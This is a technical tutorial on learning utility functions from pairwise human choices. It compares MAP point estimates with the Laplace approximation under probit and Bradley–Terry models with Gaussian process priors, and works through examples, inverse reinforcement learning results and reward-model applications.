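# Learning a utility function from human choices: point estimates and approximate Bayesian inference compared

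## Utility functions, choice data and the posterior

A utility function gives each option a number, higher for the options a person values more. An observer can't see these numbers directly but can collect choice data, which are records of which option the person picked from a set. The set is usually a pair, and each record is then called a pairwise comparison. Preference learning means using statistics to infer the utility function from these records. Economists use it to forecast how people will travel, shops use it to recommend products, and AI developers use it to train reward models, the neural networks that score a chatbot's answers by how much people would like them.

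The result can be the single function that best fits the records and the analyst's prior assumptions, or a probability distribution over functions, which also represents how much the records leave undecided. The distribution is more informative but harder to compute, so people who want it usually settle for an approximation or a batch of random samples. In practice, it matters how close these substitutes come, how much computing time they take, and whether the difference ever changes a decision. These questions all start from the same mathematical object, the posterior distribution.

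### Noisy choices

Suppose for now that the person makes no errors when choosing. Under the standard definition, given by Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, a function u represents the person's preferences when the person prefers x to y exactly if u(x) > u(y). For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are asymmetric and negatively transitive. Asymmetry means that the person never prefers both x to y and y to x. Negative transitivity means that if the person prefers x to y, then for any third option z, the person prefers x to z, or z to y, or both.

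Real choice data break these rules all the time. People waver between options of nearly equal value, and something as small as a draught can tip a judgement about room temperature. Random utility models make room for this. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927, and McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, surveys what economists made of it. On each occasion the person's utility for an option is a fixed part, u(x), plus a random disturbance, and the person takes the option with the larger total. If the disturbances are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, their difference is also normal, with standard deviation √2σ. The probability of choosing A over B is therefore

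P(A over B) = Φ( (u(A) − u(B)) / (√2σ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is the probit likelihood, which Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, derived in just this way. Two options of equal utility give a coin toss. When the gap equals √2σ the person picks the better option about 84% of the time, and when it is twice that, about 98%.

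Replace the normal disturbances with draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) and the same argument gives the logit likelihood,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

Most people know this as the Bradley–Terry model. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Ernst Zermelo (1929) and to Bradley and Terry (1952). In its older form, each option has a positive strength, the exponential of its utility, and its probability of winning is its share of the pair's total strength. The logit and probit curves never differ by more than one percentage point if one is stretched by a factor of about 1.7. The choice between them matters more for the algebra, because a normal prior gives a closed-form posterior with probit terms but not with logit terms.

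Both models make the questionable assumption that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. No set of utilities can therefore reproduce a cycle like that of rock, paper and scissors. Fang and colleagues describe the restriction by counting parameters. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities for n options, but the Bradley–Terry model has only n − 1 free parameters to match them. For ten options, that is 9 parameters for 45 probabilities. Having so few parameters makes it possible to learn the model from a few comparisons, but can also make its probabilities wrong.

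Menus with more than two options create another problem for the logit model, which McFadden illustrates with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour. Someone who is indifferent between the pony and a bicycle should still choose the pony about half the time when the second bicycle is added, but the model predicts one third. Pairwise choices avoid this problem, which is one reason preference learning usually uses them.

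### A prior over utility functions

The simplest useful assumption about u is that it is linear in an option's measurable features. For example, the utility of a flat might be one weight times its floor area plus another times its rent. The unknowns are then a handful of weights, and a Bayesian puts a normal prior on them. Linearity is often too rigid. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe a fictional person, Alice, whose utility for room temperature has three peaks, for exercise, work and relaxing. A linear utility can't have these peaks because it can only rise or fall steadily with temperature.

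A Gaussian process (GP) is a more forgiving prior. It treats the function itself as random, and requires only that its values at any finite set of options be jointly normal. The mean is usually zero. A kernel k(x, x′) supplies the covariance between the utilities of any two options, and a common choice for a single feature is

k(x, x′) = v exp( −(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²) ).

Here v is the prior variance of each utility, and the length-scale ℓ controls how quickly the function can change. Under this kernel nearby options have similar utilities, so a comparison between 19° and 15° also gives some information about 18°. With a linear kernel instead, the Gaussian process reduces to the linear utility with normally distributed weights.

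Choices depend on differences between utilities. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023) note in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* that a Gaussian process prior on u implies one on these differences. The prior variance of u(A) − u(B) is k(A, A) + k(B, B) − 2k(A, B), which is small when A and B are close under the kernel k.

Now let f be the list of utilities at the n options that appear in the data, K their n × n prior covariance matrix, and D a set of m comparisons, in the k-th of which the person chose aₖ over bₖ. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the distribution over utilities after seeing the choices:

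p(f | D) = N(f; 0, K) × ∏ₖ Φ( (u(aₖ) − u(bₖ)) / (√2σ) ) / p(D).

The product assumes that the choices are independent given the utilities. The denominator p(D) is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over the prior. It makes the posterior integrate to one, and analysts also use it to choose settings such as v and ℓ. Chu and Ghahramani point out the practical advantage of having only n unknowns, one per distinct option, however many comparisons there are.

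### What choices leave open

If the person never errs, the data contain only an ordering of the options. Cubing every utility, or taking its exponential, does not change which option wins each comparison. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, conclude that a machine that learns what a person wants by watching choices can recover the utility function only up to an increasing transformation, however long it watches. The prior variance v then has no effect on which orderings are probable, and Benavoli and Azzimonti fix it at 1.

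Noise in a person's choices adds information about the size of utility differences. If someone chooses A over B 84 times in 100 and C over D 55 times in 100, the utility gap between A and B is larger than the gap between C and D, and we can estimate roughly how much larger from the frequencies. Cubing the utilities would preserve the ranking of the options but predict the wrong frequencies.

Choices still leave the zero point and scale of utility undetermined. Adding a constant to every utility changes no difference and hence no choice. Multiplying every total utility by a positive constant also changes no choice, as Heiss notes of random utility models generally, because it scales the noise along with the fixed parts. The analyst therefore has to set the scale by convention, usually by making the standard deviation of the noise in a comparison equal to 1. The probability of choosing A over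 B is then Φ(u(A) − u(B)), and utility is measured in units of the person's own noise.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) raises the same issue with a model in which a sensitivity parameter multiplies the expected utilities. At zero sensitivity the agent chooses at random, and as sensitivity grows without limit the agent always takes the best option. The choices depend only on the product of sensitivity and utility difference, so doubling the utilities and halving the sensitivity leaves every predicted choice unchanged. This makes it risky to compare the learned utilities of two people, because someone who chooses consistently and someone who cares a great deal can leave identical records. Choices between uncertain prospects are harder still to interpret, because they also depend on beliefs about what will happen. In Helzner's simulations, beliefs and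 utilities traded off against each other, and samples of realistic size barely narrowed down either.

Choice data provide evidence about *preference strength*, meaning a difference in utility, only between options connected by a chain of similar comparisons, as *ResponseRank* (2025) stresses for reward models. If people compare recipes only with recipes and poems only with poems, the data don't place recipes and poems on one scale. Bayes' rule still gives a distribution for the difference in utility between a recipe and a poem, but that distribution comes mostly from the prior.

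### The person's noise and the learner's ignorance

Two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse here. The person chooses noisily, and would do so even if an observer knew u perfectly. The likelihood describes this noise. The posterior describes the learner's uncertainty about u, which shrinks with more data, while the noise in the choices stays the same.

In Benavoli and Azzimonti's temperature example, uncertainty about Alice's utility function shrinks as comparisons are added, although the noise in her answers stays the same. They first simulate her answers to 19 comparisons between whole-degree temperatures from 10° to 25°, with enough noise that two answers contradict her true utility. None of the 19 involves 18°, so the posterior for u(20) − u(18) straddles zero and it is unclear which of the two temperatures she prefers. With 40 comparisons, the probability that she prefers 20° is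 close to 1, even though the data still include no direct comparison of 18° and 20°.

If the noise model is wrong, the posterior can misstate the uncertainty about the utility function. In another simulation, each temperature has one random shift that stays the same in every comparison. Comparisons that share these shifts provide less evidence than the same number with independent noise. A model that allowed for the shared shifts, fitted to 80 comparisons, recovered Alice's utility reasonably well. The ordinary probit model, fitted to the same data, assumes fresh noise in every comparison, so it treated the shifts as real preferences and was overconfident in the result.

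What counts as noise also depends partly on interpretation. McFadden observes that one person who draws a new utility function at each choice is formally equivalent to a population with fixed but differing utilities, from which the experimenter picks someone at random each time. Part of the "noise" in data pooled over many people may therefore be differences in what they prefer. A learner with only one choice from each person cannot separate these differences from error.

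### One difference and one choice

The smallest possible case has an exact answer. A person chooses once between two options, A and B, and picks A. The utility difference is d = u(A) − u(B), in units where the noise in a comparison has standard deviation 1. The prior is d ~ N(0, s²) with s² = 1, and the probability of choosing A is Φ(d).

Write φ for the standard normal density. The posterior density of d is φ(d)Φ(d) divided by the marginal likelihood, and the marginal likelihood is ½, because before the choice nothing distinguished A from B. So

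p(d | A) = 2 φ(d) Φ(d).

This posterior is not Gaussian, because the logarithm of a Gaussian density is quadratic and the logarithm here is −d²/2 + log Φ(d) plus a constant. For large positive d, Φ(d) is nearly 1 and its logarithm is nearly zero, so the posterior falls off as the prior does. For large negative d, log Φ(d) itself behaves roughly like −d²/2, so the density falls about as fast as a Gaussian with half the prior's variance. The choice of A therefore thins the left tail but barely changes the shape of the right, so the posterior is skewed. Each further comparison multiplies the density by another asymmetric factor of the same kind.

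When s² = 1, the posterior is only mildly asymmetric. The density above is the derivative of Φ(d)², so Φ(d)² is the posterior's cumulative distribution function, and its inverse gives the percentiles. The median is 0.545, the 5th percentile is about 1.3 below the median, and the 95th is about 1.4 above it. The asymmetry is much stronger when the prior is wide compared with the noise, because Φ(d) is then close to a step function on the prior's scale and removes nearly all the probability below zero.

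The mean takes one integration by parts. Since the derivative of φ(d) is −dφ(d),

E[d | A] = 2 ∫ d φ(d) Φ(d) dd = 2 ∫ φ(d)² dd = 1/√π ≈ 0.564.

Φ(d) is ½ plus a remainder that is antisymmetric about zero. The remainder cancels in the integral for E[d² | A], so E[d² | A] equals its prior value of 1. Subtracting the squared mean, 1/π, gives a variance of 1 − 1/π ≈ 0.682, down from 1 under the prior.

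The probability that the person would choose A again is the average of Φ(d) over the posterior. Substituting t = Φ(d) turns it into

P(A again | A) = 2 ∫ φ(d) Φ(d)² dd = 2 ∫₀¹ t² dt = 2/3.

The probability that d is below zero is Φ(0)² = ¼ under the same cumulative distribution, so after one choice of A there is still a one in four chance that the person values B more.

Plugging the posterior mean into the likelihood gives a probability of Φ(0.564) ≈ 0.714 for the next choice, which is too confident. The exact probability, 2/3, is lower because it averages over values of d that the single choice has not excluded.

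We can also use the example to compare the two kinds of uncertainty. If we code the next choice as 1 for A and 0 for B, its variance before any data is 1/4, of which 1/6 comes from the person's noise and 1/12 from not knowing d. After the person chooses A, the variance falls to 2/9. The noise still contributes 1/6, while not knowing d now contributes only 1/18. Even a learner that knew d exactly would still face most of the uncertainty about the person's next choice.

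These calculations are simple because there is one unknown and one choice. With 50 options and 200 comparisons, the posterior is a 50-dimensional Gaussian multiplied by 200 probit factors, and no substitution makes the integrals easy. The exact posterior has been proved to be a skew Gaussian process, but computing means and probabilities from it still takes numerical work. Four methods are in common use. MAP estimation keeps only the utility function with the highest posterior density. The Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on that function and sets its spread from the posterior's curvature there. Expectation propagation also builds a Gaussian, but does so by matching means and variances one likelihood factor at a time. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples from the skewed posterior itself.

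## The MAP estimate: one best-fitting utility function

The posterior is a prior multiplied by one probit factor for each comparison. Its logarithm is therefore a sum, and the MAP estimate is the list of utilities f that makes this sum as large as possible:

log p(f | D) = Σₖ log Φ(zₖ) − ½ fᵀK⁻¹f + constant, with zₖ = u(aₖ) − u(bₖ).

Utility is in units of the noise in a comparison, as before. The sum over comparisons is the log likelihood, which rises as the utilities fit the choices better. The next term is the log of the Gaussian prior, which penalizes utilities that are far from zero or that differ sharply between options that are similar under the kernel. The marginal likelihood p(D) does not depend on f, so it is included in the constant.

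Without the prior term, MAP estimation is maximum likelihood, the standard non-Bayesian method. The prior term acts as a penalty, so statisticians also call MAP estimation penalised maximum likelihood. For a linear utility whose weights each have prior variance v, the penalty is the sum of the squared weights divided by 2v, as in ridge regression. A small v keeps the weights near zero, and as v grows the estimate approaches the maximum likelihood estimate.

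### Climbing to the peak

The first derivative of log Φ(z) is r(z) = φ(z)/Φ(z), and the second is −r(z)(z + r(z)). The second derivative is negative everywhere, so each comparison adds a concave function of the utilities to the log posterior. The Gaussian term is strictly concave, so the log posterior is too. The posterior therefore has exactly one peak, as Chu and Ghahramani prove, and a hill-climbing method will reach it. This guarantee also holds for the logit likelihood and for the weights of a linear utility, but not for the parameters of a neural network, because the network's output is not linear in them.

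At the peak the slope is zero, which gives f = Kg. The vector g has one entry per option, which is the sum of r(z) over the comparisons the option won minus the sum over those it lost. r(z) is about 0.06 at z = 2, 0.80 at z = 0 and 2.4 at z = −2, so choices that the fitted utilities already predict hardly affect the estimate, while surprising ones affect it strongly.

Since g depends on f, the equation has no direct solution. Newton's method starts from a guess, replaces the log posterior with the quadratic that has the same slope and curvature there, jumps to the top of the quadratic, and repeats:

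f ← f + (K⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹ (g − K⁻¹f).

The matrix Λ contains the negative second derivatives of the log likelihood, which the Laplace approximation later reuses to measure uncertainty. Each step takes time proportional to n³ for n distinct options, which is negligible for 50 options but prohibitive for a million.

In the running example, with s² = 1 and one choice of A, the objective is −d²/2 + log Φ(d), which peaks where d = r(d). Starting from d = 0, Newton's method moves to 0.488 and then to 0.506, which is correct to three decimals.

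### When every choice agrees

Maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate if the person is perfectly consistent, meaning that some utility function ranks every chosen option above the rejected one. After a single choice of A, for example, the likelihood is Φ(d), which keeps rising as d grows. With more comparisons, multiplying such a utility function by larger and larger constants pushes every factor of the likelihood towards 1.

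Benavoli and Azzimonti also give an error-free version of their temperature example, in which all 19 of Alice's answers fit a single ordering. If each chosen temperature has a utility at least one unit above that of the rejected one, the joint probability of these answers is at least 0.037. Doubling the utilities raises this bound to 0.64, and tripling them raises it to 0.97.

A few contradictory answers may not prevent this. If each option has its own free utility, a finite maximum exists only if, for every split of the options into two groups, each group contains an option that beat one in the other group. An option that won all its comparisons violates this condition, and small data sets often contain one.

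A Gaussian prior solves the problem, because its penalty grows with the square of the utilities while the log likelihood cannot exceed zero. But the size of the estimated utilities depends heavily on the prior. After one choice of A, the MAP estimate of d is 0.506 if s² = 1 and 1.85 if s² = 25.

Reward models have a similar fault. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes how the predicted preference probabilities of Bradley–Terry reward models converge to 1. It adds a regularising term to keep the optimum at finite score differences, much as the Gaussian penalty does here.

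### Overconfident predictions

The simplest way to predict the next choice is to put the MAP estimate into the likelihood. In the running example, this gives a probability of Φ(0.506) ≈ 0.694 that the person chooses A, compared with the exact value of 2/3.

Plugging in one value tends to overstate confidence. Suppose the posterior for d is symmetric about some positive m. The probability of choosing A is Φ(m) if the true difference is m, and it falls more if the difference is m − t than it rises if the difference is m + t, because the normal density is lower further from zero. The average over the two is therefore below Φ(m). For a Gaussian posterior with mean m and variance V, the average is Φ(m/√(1 + V)), and plugging in one value amounts to setting V to zero. Uncertainty about the utilities thus has the same effect as extra noise in the choice.

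The actual posterior is skewed, with its mode closer to zero than its mean, and here this offsets part of the error. Plugging in the mean gave a worse prediction, 0.714. The mode's overconfidence is clearer with a wide prior. With s² = 25, the exact probability of a second choice of A is 0.911, but the MAP estimate gives 0.968, which understates the chance of B almost threefold.

A point estimate also doesn't measure how uncertain the machine is about the utility function. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the machine needs such a measure if it is to defer to a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

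### Mode, mean and the choice of scale

The mode is where the posterior density peaks, so it depends only on the density nearby, whereas the mean depends on the whole distribution, with distant values counting in proportion to their distance. In the running example the right tail is longer, so the mode (0.506) is below the median (0.545) and the median is below the mean (0.564). With s² = 25, the mean is 3.91, more than twice the mode.

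The mode also depends on how the analyst writes down the unknown. Suppose the analyst describes the person by p = Φ(d), the probability of choosing A, instead of by d. The model and the data stay the same. The prior with s² = 1 makes every p between 0 and 1 equally likely, and after one choice of A the posterior density is 2p. This density peaks at p = 1, so the MAP estimate is now that the person will always choose A. The MAP estimate of d implied a probability of 0.694.

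Now suppose the analyst uses the ratio of strengths, e^d, as in the older form of the Bradley–Terry model. The posterior for this ratio peaks at about 0.88. A ratio below 1 means that B is better, although the only evidence is a choice of A.

These shifts occur because a density is probability per unit of the scale. Stretching part of the scale spreads the same probability over more units and lowers the density there. The median does not shift, since Φ(0.545) ≈ 0.707 is also the median of p. The maximum likelihood estimate does not shift either, because it uses no density over the unknown, and the exact prediction of 2/3 is the same on every scale. A MAP estimate therefore means little unless the analyst says which quantity had the Gaussian prior.

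### The case for a single function

Despite these faults, most large systems use point estimates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward model training as logistic regression on reward differences, which produces one function. This training needs only gradients, so it scales to networks far too large for the n³ computation above.

The faults also shrink as data accumulate. With s² = 1, the exact probability of A after k choices of A in n trials is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the person chose A 70 times in 100, this is 0.696, and the MAP estimate gives 0.697. Many proofs show the same convergence for larger problems. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) lists work showing that maximum likelihood recovers the true parameters of a Bradley–Terry model if the data follow that model. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward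 Modeling* (2024) proves that estimated rewards converge to the true ones up to an additive constant. Its error bound is loose for pairs whose rewards are far apart, because one option then nearly always wins and the data show little about how much better it is.

With few comparisons per option, the mode and the mean may not have converged, so an analyst who wants a single function still has to choose between them.

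### The dispute over the posterior mean

Researchers have argued about this choice mostly in inverse reinforcement learning, where a learner watches an expert act over many steps and infers a reward function, which assigns a utility to each state of the environment. The usual likelihood extends the logit model to several options, which are now the actions available to the expert. The utility of an action is the total discounted reward that follows if the expert acts optimally afterwards. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state.

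Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, favour the posterior mean. It minimises the expected squared error in the rewards, and the policy that is optimal for the mean reward also has the smallest expected loss. The second result holds because a fixed policy's total reward is a sum of the state rewards, weighted by how often and how soon the policy visits each state. Averaging this sum over the posterior therefore gives the same result as computing it with the mean rewards. Ramachandran and Amir add that the posterior in these problems typically has several peaks, so the highest may be unrepresentative.

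Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reply that the posterior mean can contradict the observed behaviour because it averages in infinitely many reward functions that do. Their example has five states in a row with true rewards 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The first action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the second returns to the leftmost state. The optimal policy always takes the first action. The learner is given this policy and the three zero rewards, and has to infer the two end rewards. The policy for the posterior mean wrongly chooses the second action in the leftmost state, while the policy for the MAP reward is correct in every state.

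The example favours MAP more than it appears to. Choi and Kim centre normal priors with variance 1 on the true end rewards, but also restrict both rewards to lie between 0 and 1. This gives MAP an advantage over the posterior mean, because the restricted priors still peak at the true values, 0.1 and 1, but have means of about 0.47 and 0.54. With a uniform prior, MAP still succeeds and the posterior mean does even worse. But perfectly consistent behaviour makes the likelihood favour extreme rewards, as in the earlier maximum likelihood cases, and the true rewards in this example are near the extreme.

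Choi and Kim also ran both methods on simulated grids, with the same priors and likelihood, and concluded that MAP was consistently better. Their results support this for the Gaussian prior that had generated the true rewards. In the smallest problem, the loss from following the learned policy was 0.16 for MAP and 2.21 for the mean, but the gap was much smaller in the other three. With a uniform prior, MAP had a larger error in the reward weights than the mean in all four problems, and a larger policy loss in one.

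Even the cases where MAP did better don't refute the theorem, which assumes that the likelihood is correct and the mean is exact. The simulated experts followed their optimal policies without error, but the likelihood assumed that they sometimes chose badly. The means also came from a sampler that converged slowly, so they may have been inaccurate. MAP may well be the safer choice when the noise model is wrong or the mean is inaccurate.

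Two later experiments tested this question using pairwise preferences. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, ranked 12 mediocre demonstrations of each of five Atari games and sampled reward functions from the posterior. They trained one policy on the mean reward and another on the MAP reward. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, repeated the comparison with differently trained features and more samples. The average game scores were as follows.

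| Game | Mean, Brown and Niekum | MAP, Brown and Niekum | Mean, Brown and colleagues | MAP, Brown and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 879 | 1,843 | 5,505 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 393 | 420 | 391 | 393 |
| Enduro | 450 | 570 | 488 | 135 |
| Seaquest | 967 | 571 | 735 | 606 |
| Space Invaders | 1,438 | 1,440 | 1,119 | 961 |

MAP scored higher in four games in the earlier experiment and two in the later one, and several margins were tiny. In Enduro, the order reversed between the experiments. These scores give no general reason to prefer either estimate, and the features seem to have mattered at least as much as the choice between them.

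Saving computation is a better argument for MAP in inverse reinforcement learning. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the original sampling method has to solve a planning problem for each reward function it tries, possibly thousands of times. Learning from pairwise preferences doesn't require this planning, and Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop by varying only the last layer of a neural network.

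Recent Bayesian work still follows Ramachandran and Amir in how it chooses actions. The learner in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the policy that is optimal for the posterior mean reward. The objection that the posterior may have several peaks does not apply to the probit model with a Gaussian prior, and in the running example the mode and the mean both favour A for any value of s².

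A point estimate can lead to good play and still give poor probabilities for the expert's actions. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) compares an approximate posterior with IQ-Learn, which learns a single estimate of the long-run value of each action. In the Atari game Pong, the two scored almost the same, 19.7 for the posterior and 20.0 for IQ-Learn. But on expert actions held out from training, the log likelihood was −2.1 for the posterior and −12.4 for IQ-Learn, which gave very low probabilities to some of the expert's moves. The two log likelihoods come from slightly different formulas, but a gap this large is what overconfidence would produce.

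## The Laplace approximation: a Gaussian fitted at the peak

A MAP estimate doesn't show how far the true utilities might lie from it. The remedy that takes the least computation is to check how sharply the posterior falls away from its peak. Utilities far from the estimate are less probable the more steeply it falls. The Laplace approximation uses this steepness to set the spread of a Gaussian centred at the peak, and Chu and Ghahramani based their 2005 algorithm for preference learning on it.

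### From curvature to covariance

Close to its peak, a smooth function looks like a parabola. Write f̂ for the MAP estimate. The slope of the log posterior is zero there, so its Taylor expansion up to second order is

log p(f | D) ≈ log p(f̂ | D) − ½ (f − f̂)ᵀ (K⁻¹ + Λ) (f − f̂).

The exponential of a quadratic like this is a Gaussian, which gives

p(f | D) ≈ N( f; f̂, (K⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹ ).

K⁻¹ is the precision (inverse covariance) of the prior, and Λ is the precision the choices add. Newton's method uses K⁻¹ + Λ at every step, so once it has found the MAP estimate, the Laplace approximation takes little extra work.

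Each comparison changes four entries of Λ. If the fitted utility of the chosen option exceeds that of the rejected one by z, the comparison adds w(z) = r(z)(z + r(z)) to the diagonal entries of both options and subtracts it from the two entries that link them. The weight w is 0.11 at z = 2, 0.64 at z = 0 and 0.89 at z = −2, so a choice that the fitted utilities already predict adds little precision. In ordinary Gaussian process regression, by contrast, every measurement adds a fixed amount of precision whatever its value, as Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*. Predicting how much a comparison will reduce the uncertainty therefore requires averaging over its two possible answers.

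Adding the same amount to every utility changes no comparison, so the rows of Λ sum to zero and the prior alone sets the overall level of the utilities. A single utility can therefore keep a large variance even when its differences from the others are well determined.

### Predicting new choices

The prior connects options in the data to options outside it. Let kₓ be the list of prior covariances between the utility of a new option x and the utilities of the n options in the data. Under the Laplace approximation, the mean utility of x is

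μ(x) = kₓᵀ K⁻¹ f̂,

and the covariance between the utilities of two new options is

c(x, y) = k(x, y) − kₓᵀ (K + Λ⁻¹)⁻¹ k_y.

Since its rows sum to zero, Λ has no inverse, and Menn and colleagues add a small positive number to its diagonal to get round this. The variance of the utility difference is V = c(x, x) + c(y, y) − 2c(x, y), and the probability that the person chooses x over y is

P(x over y) ≈ Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(1 + V) ).

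The Laplace approximation and the plug-in prediction from the MAP estimate always favour the same option, but the Laplace probability is closer to one half, especially for options unlike any in the data.

In the running example, with s² = 1 and one choice of A, the prior contributes 1 to the curvature at the peak and the choice contributes 0.512. The approximation is therefore a Gaussian with mean 0.506 and variance 1/1.512 ≈ 0.661. It gives a probability of Φ(0.506/√1.661) ≈ 0.653 that the person chooses A again. The exact probability is 0.667 and the MAP estimate gave 0.694, so the Laplace approximation underestimates the probability by about half as much as the MAP estimate overestimates it. After a second choice of A, the mean rises to 0.765 and the variance falls to 0.532.

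### Setting the hyperparameters

Chu and Ghahramani set the length-scale and the noise level by maximising the marginal likelihood p(D). Its exact value is an integral over all n utilities, but replacing the posterior with the Gaussian makes the integral easy:

log p(D) ≈ Σₖ log Φ(zₖ) − ½ f̂ᵀK⁻¹f̂ − ½ log det(I + KΛ).

The first term rewards a good fit to the choices, and the second penalises utilities that are improbable under the prior. The determinant grows as the posterior becomes narrower than the prior, so the last term penalises priors so flexible that the choices rule out most of the utilities they allow.

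Their kernel fixes the prior variance of each utility at 1, and they adjust the noise σ instead. For two options with unrelated utilities, this is equivalent to setting s² in the running example to 1/σ². They also tried a kernel with a separate length-scale for each feature, which can learn to ignore irrelevant features. A grid search over dozens of length-scales would take far too long, so they derived the gradient of the approximate marginal likelihood and used it to search for a maximum. The search can end at different local maxima, so they recommend starting from several points and keeping the best result.

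### The experiments of 2005

Chu and Ghahramani compared their algorithm with a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. They turned each comparison into two labelled examples so that the classifier could be used on preferences. The first test used five standard datasets that attach a number to each item, such as the price of a house or the age of an abalone. The item with the higher number counted as preferred. They trained on 100 to 1,000 pairs, tested on 20,000 others, and repeated this 20 times. The average percentages of wrongly predicted preferences were as follows.

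| Dataset | Training pairs | Features | Support vector machine | GP, one length-scale | GP, one per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrimidines | 100 | 27 | 16.0 | 14.4 | 16.6 |
| Triazines | 300 | 60 | 20.4 | 17.8 | 18.3 |
| Machine CPU | 500 | 6 | 15.3 | 12.1 | 12.9 |
| Boston housing | 700 | 13 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 10.4 |
| Abalone | 1,000 | 10 | 18.8 | 17.3 | 17.4 |

The Gaussian process with one length-scale had the lower error on all five datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on triazines, machine CPU and abalone. Separate length-scales clearly helped only on Boston housing.

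A second test measured computing time on 201 medical abstracts, which experts had graded as definitely, possibly or not relevant to a query. The two methods predicted about equally well. The support vector machine's training time grew roughly as the number of pairs to the power 2.2, so ten times as many pairs took about 160 times as long. The Gaussian process's training time hardly changed, because it depends mainly on the number of distinct abstracts.

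They also extended the model to rank labels, with a separate utility function for each label. On five classification datasets, the extended model made fewer errors than the support vector machine in predicting preferences between labels, and the difference was significant on two of them. In a simulation of an agent that ranks 2 to 10 actions by expected utility, the model's advantage grew with the number of actions.

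These results show that the model was good at ranking, but they are weak evidence about the Laplace approximation. The model's predicted winner depends only on the MAP estimate, so the covariance could affect the error rates only through the choice of hyperparameters. The comparisons in the first test also came from fixed numbers and contained no human inconsistency.

### Where the Gaussian goes wrong

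The approximation has two sources of error. It centres the Gaussian at the mode, although the best centre is usually the mean, and it takes the spread from the curvature at the mode, although the curvature varies across the posterior. Both errors vanish if the log posterior is exactly quadratic.

The running example has exact answers for comparison. The last column of the table gives the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

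| Choices | s² | Mean: exact, Laplace | Variance: exact, Laplace | Probability of A next: exact, Laplace | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A once | 1 | 0.564, 0.506 | 0.682, 0.661 | 0.667, 0.653 | 0.020 |
| A twice | 1 | 0.846, 0.765 | 0.559, 0.532 | 0.750, 0.732 | 0.031 |
| A nine times | 1 | 1.539, 1.420 | 0.344, 0.309 | 0.909, 0.893 | 0.059 |
| A 70 times in 100 | 1 | 0.518, 0.515 | 0.017, 0.017 | 0.696, 0.695 | 0.004 |
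| A once | 25 | 3.91, 1.85 | 9.70, 5.47 | 0.911, 0.767 | 0.24 |

With s² = 1 and one choice, most of the error comes from where the Gaussian is centred. Centring it at the exact posterior mean and keeping the variance at 0.661 would give a next-choice probability of 0.669, which is almost exactly right.

With the wide prior, both errors are large. At the peak, 1.85, the likelihood supplies 0.143 of the total curvature of 0.183. Further to the right the likelihood is nearly flat, leaving only the prior's curvature of 0.04, so the true posterior has a long right tail that the Gaussian misses. Because the Gaussian is symmetric, it also spreads to the left, where the choice of A has ruled out nearly all values. It therefore gives a 21% probability that the person values B more, while the exact probability is 6%. Its prediction for the next choice is even worse than the MAP estimate's prediction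 of 0.968.

A wide prior also distorts the approximate marginal likelihood. The exact marginal likelihood of a single choice is ½ for every prior variance s², so one choice carries no information about s². The Laplace approximation gives 0.496 at s² = 1 but 0.423 at s² = 25, so an analyst who maximised it would pick a small prior variance without any evidence.

### What the error bounds guarantee

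The Bernstein–von Mises theorem implies that, under standard conditions, the posterior approaches a Gaussian as data accumulate while the number of unknowns stays fixed. Preference learning often involves many unknowns, so it matters how many comparisons are needed for the Gaussian to be a good approximation. With n unknowns and m comparisons, most earlier bounds required m to be much larger than n³. Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick (2022), in *How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?*, reduced the n³ to n². Their bound on the total variation distance between the posterior and its Laplace approximation is proportional to n/√m, with a constant that depends on the model and can also grow with n.

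Katsevich (2023), in *Tight Bounds on the Laplace Approximation Accuracy in High Dimensions*, then separated the error into a main term, of order n/√m, and a remainder of order n²/m. The main term is

L = (1/12) E | Σᵢⱼₗ Tᵢⱼₗ xᵢ xⱼ xₗ |.

Here T contains the third derivatives of the log posterior at the peak, and x is a draw from the Laplace Gaussian, measured from its centre. Third derivatives describe how the curvature changes from one side of the peak to the other, so L measures the skew that a Gaussian can't represent. For one choice with s² = 1, L is 0.019, close to the actual distance of 0.020. With s² = 25, L overestimates the distance, giving 0.36 instead of 0.24, because the expansion is accurate only when the error is small.

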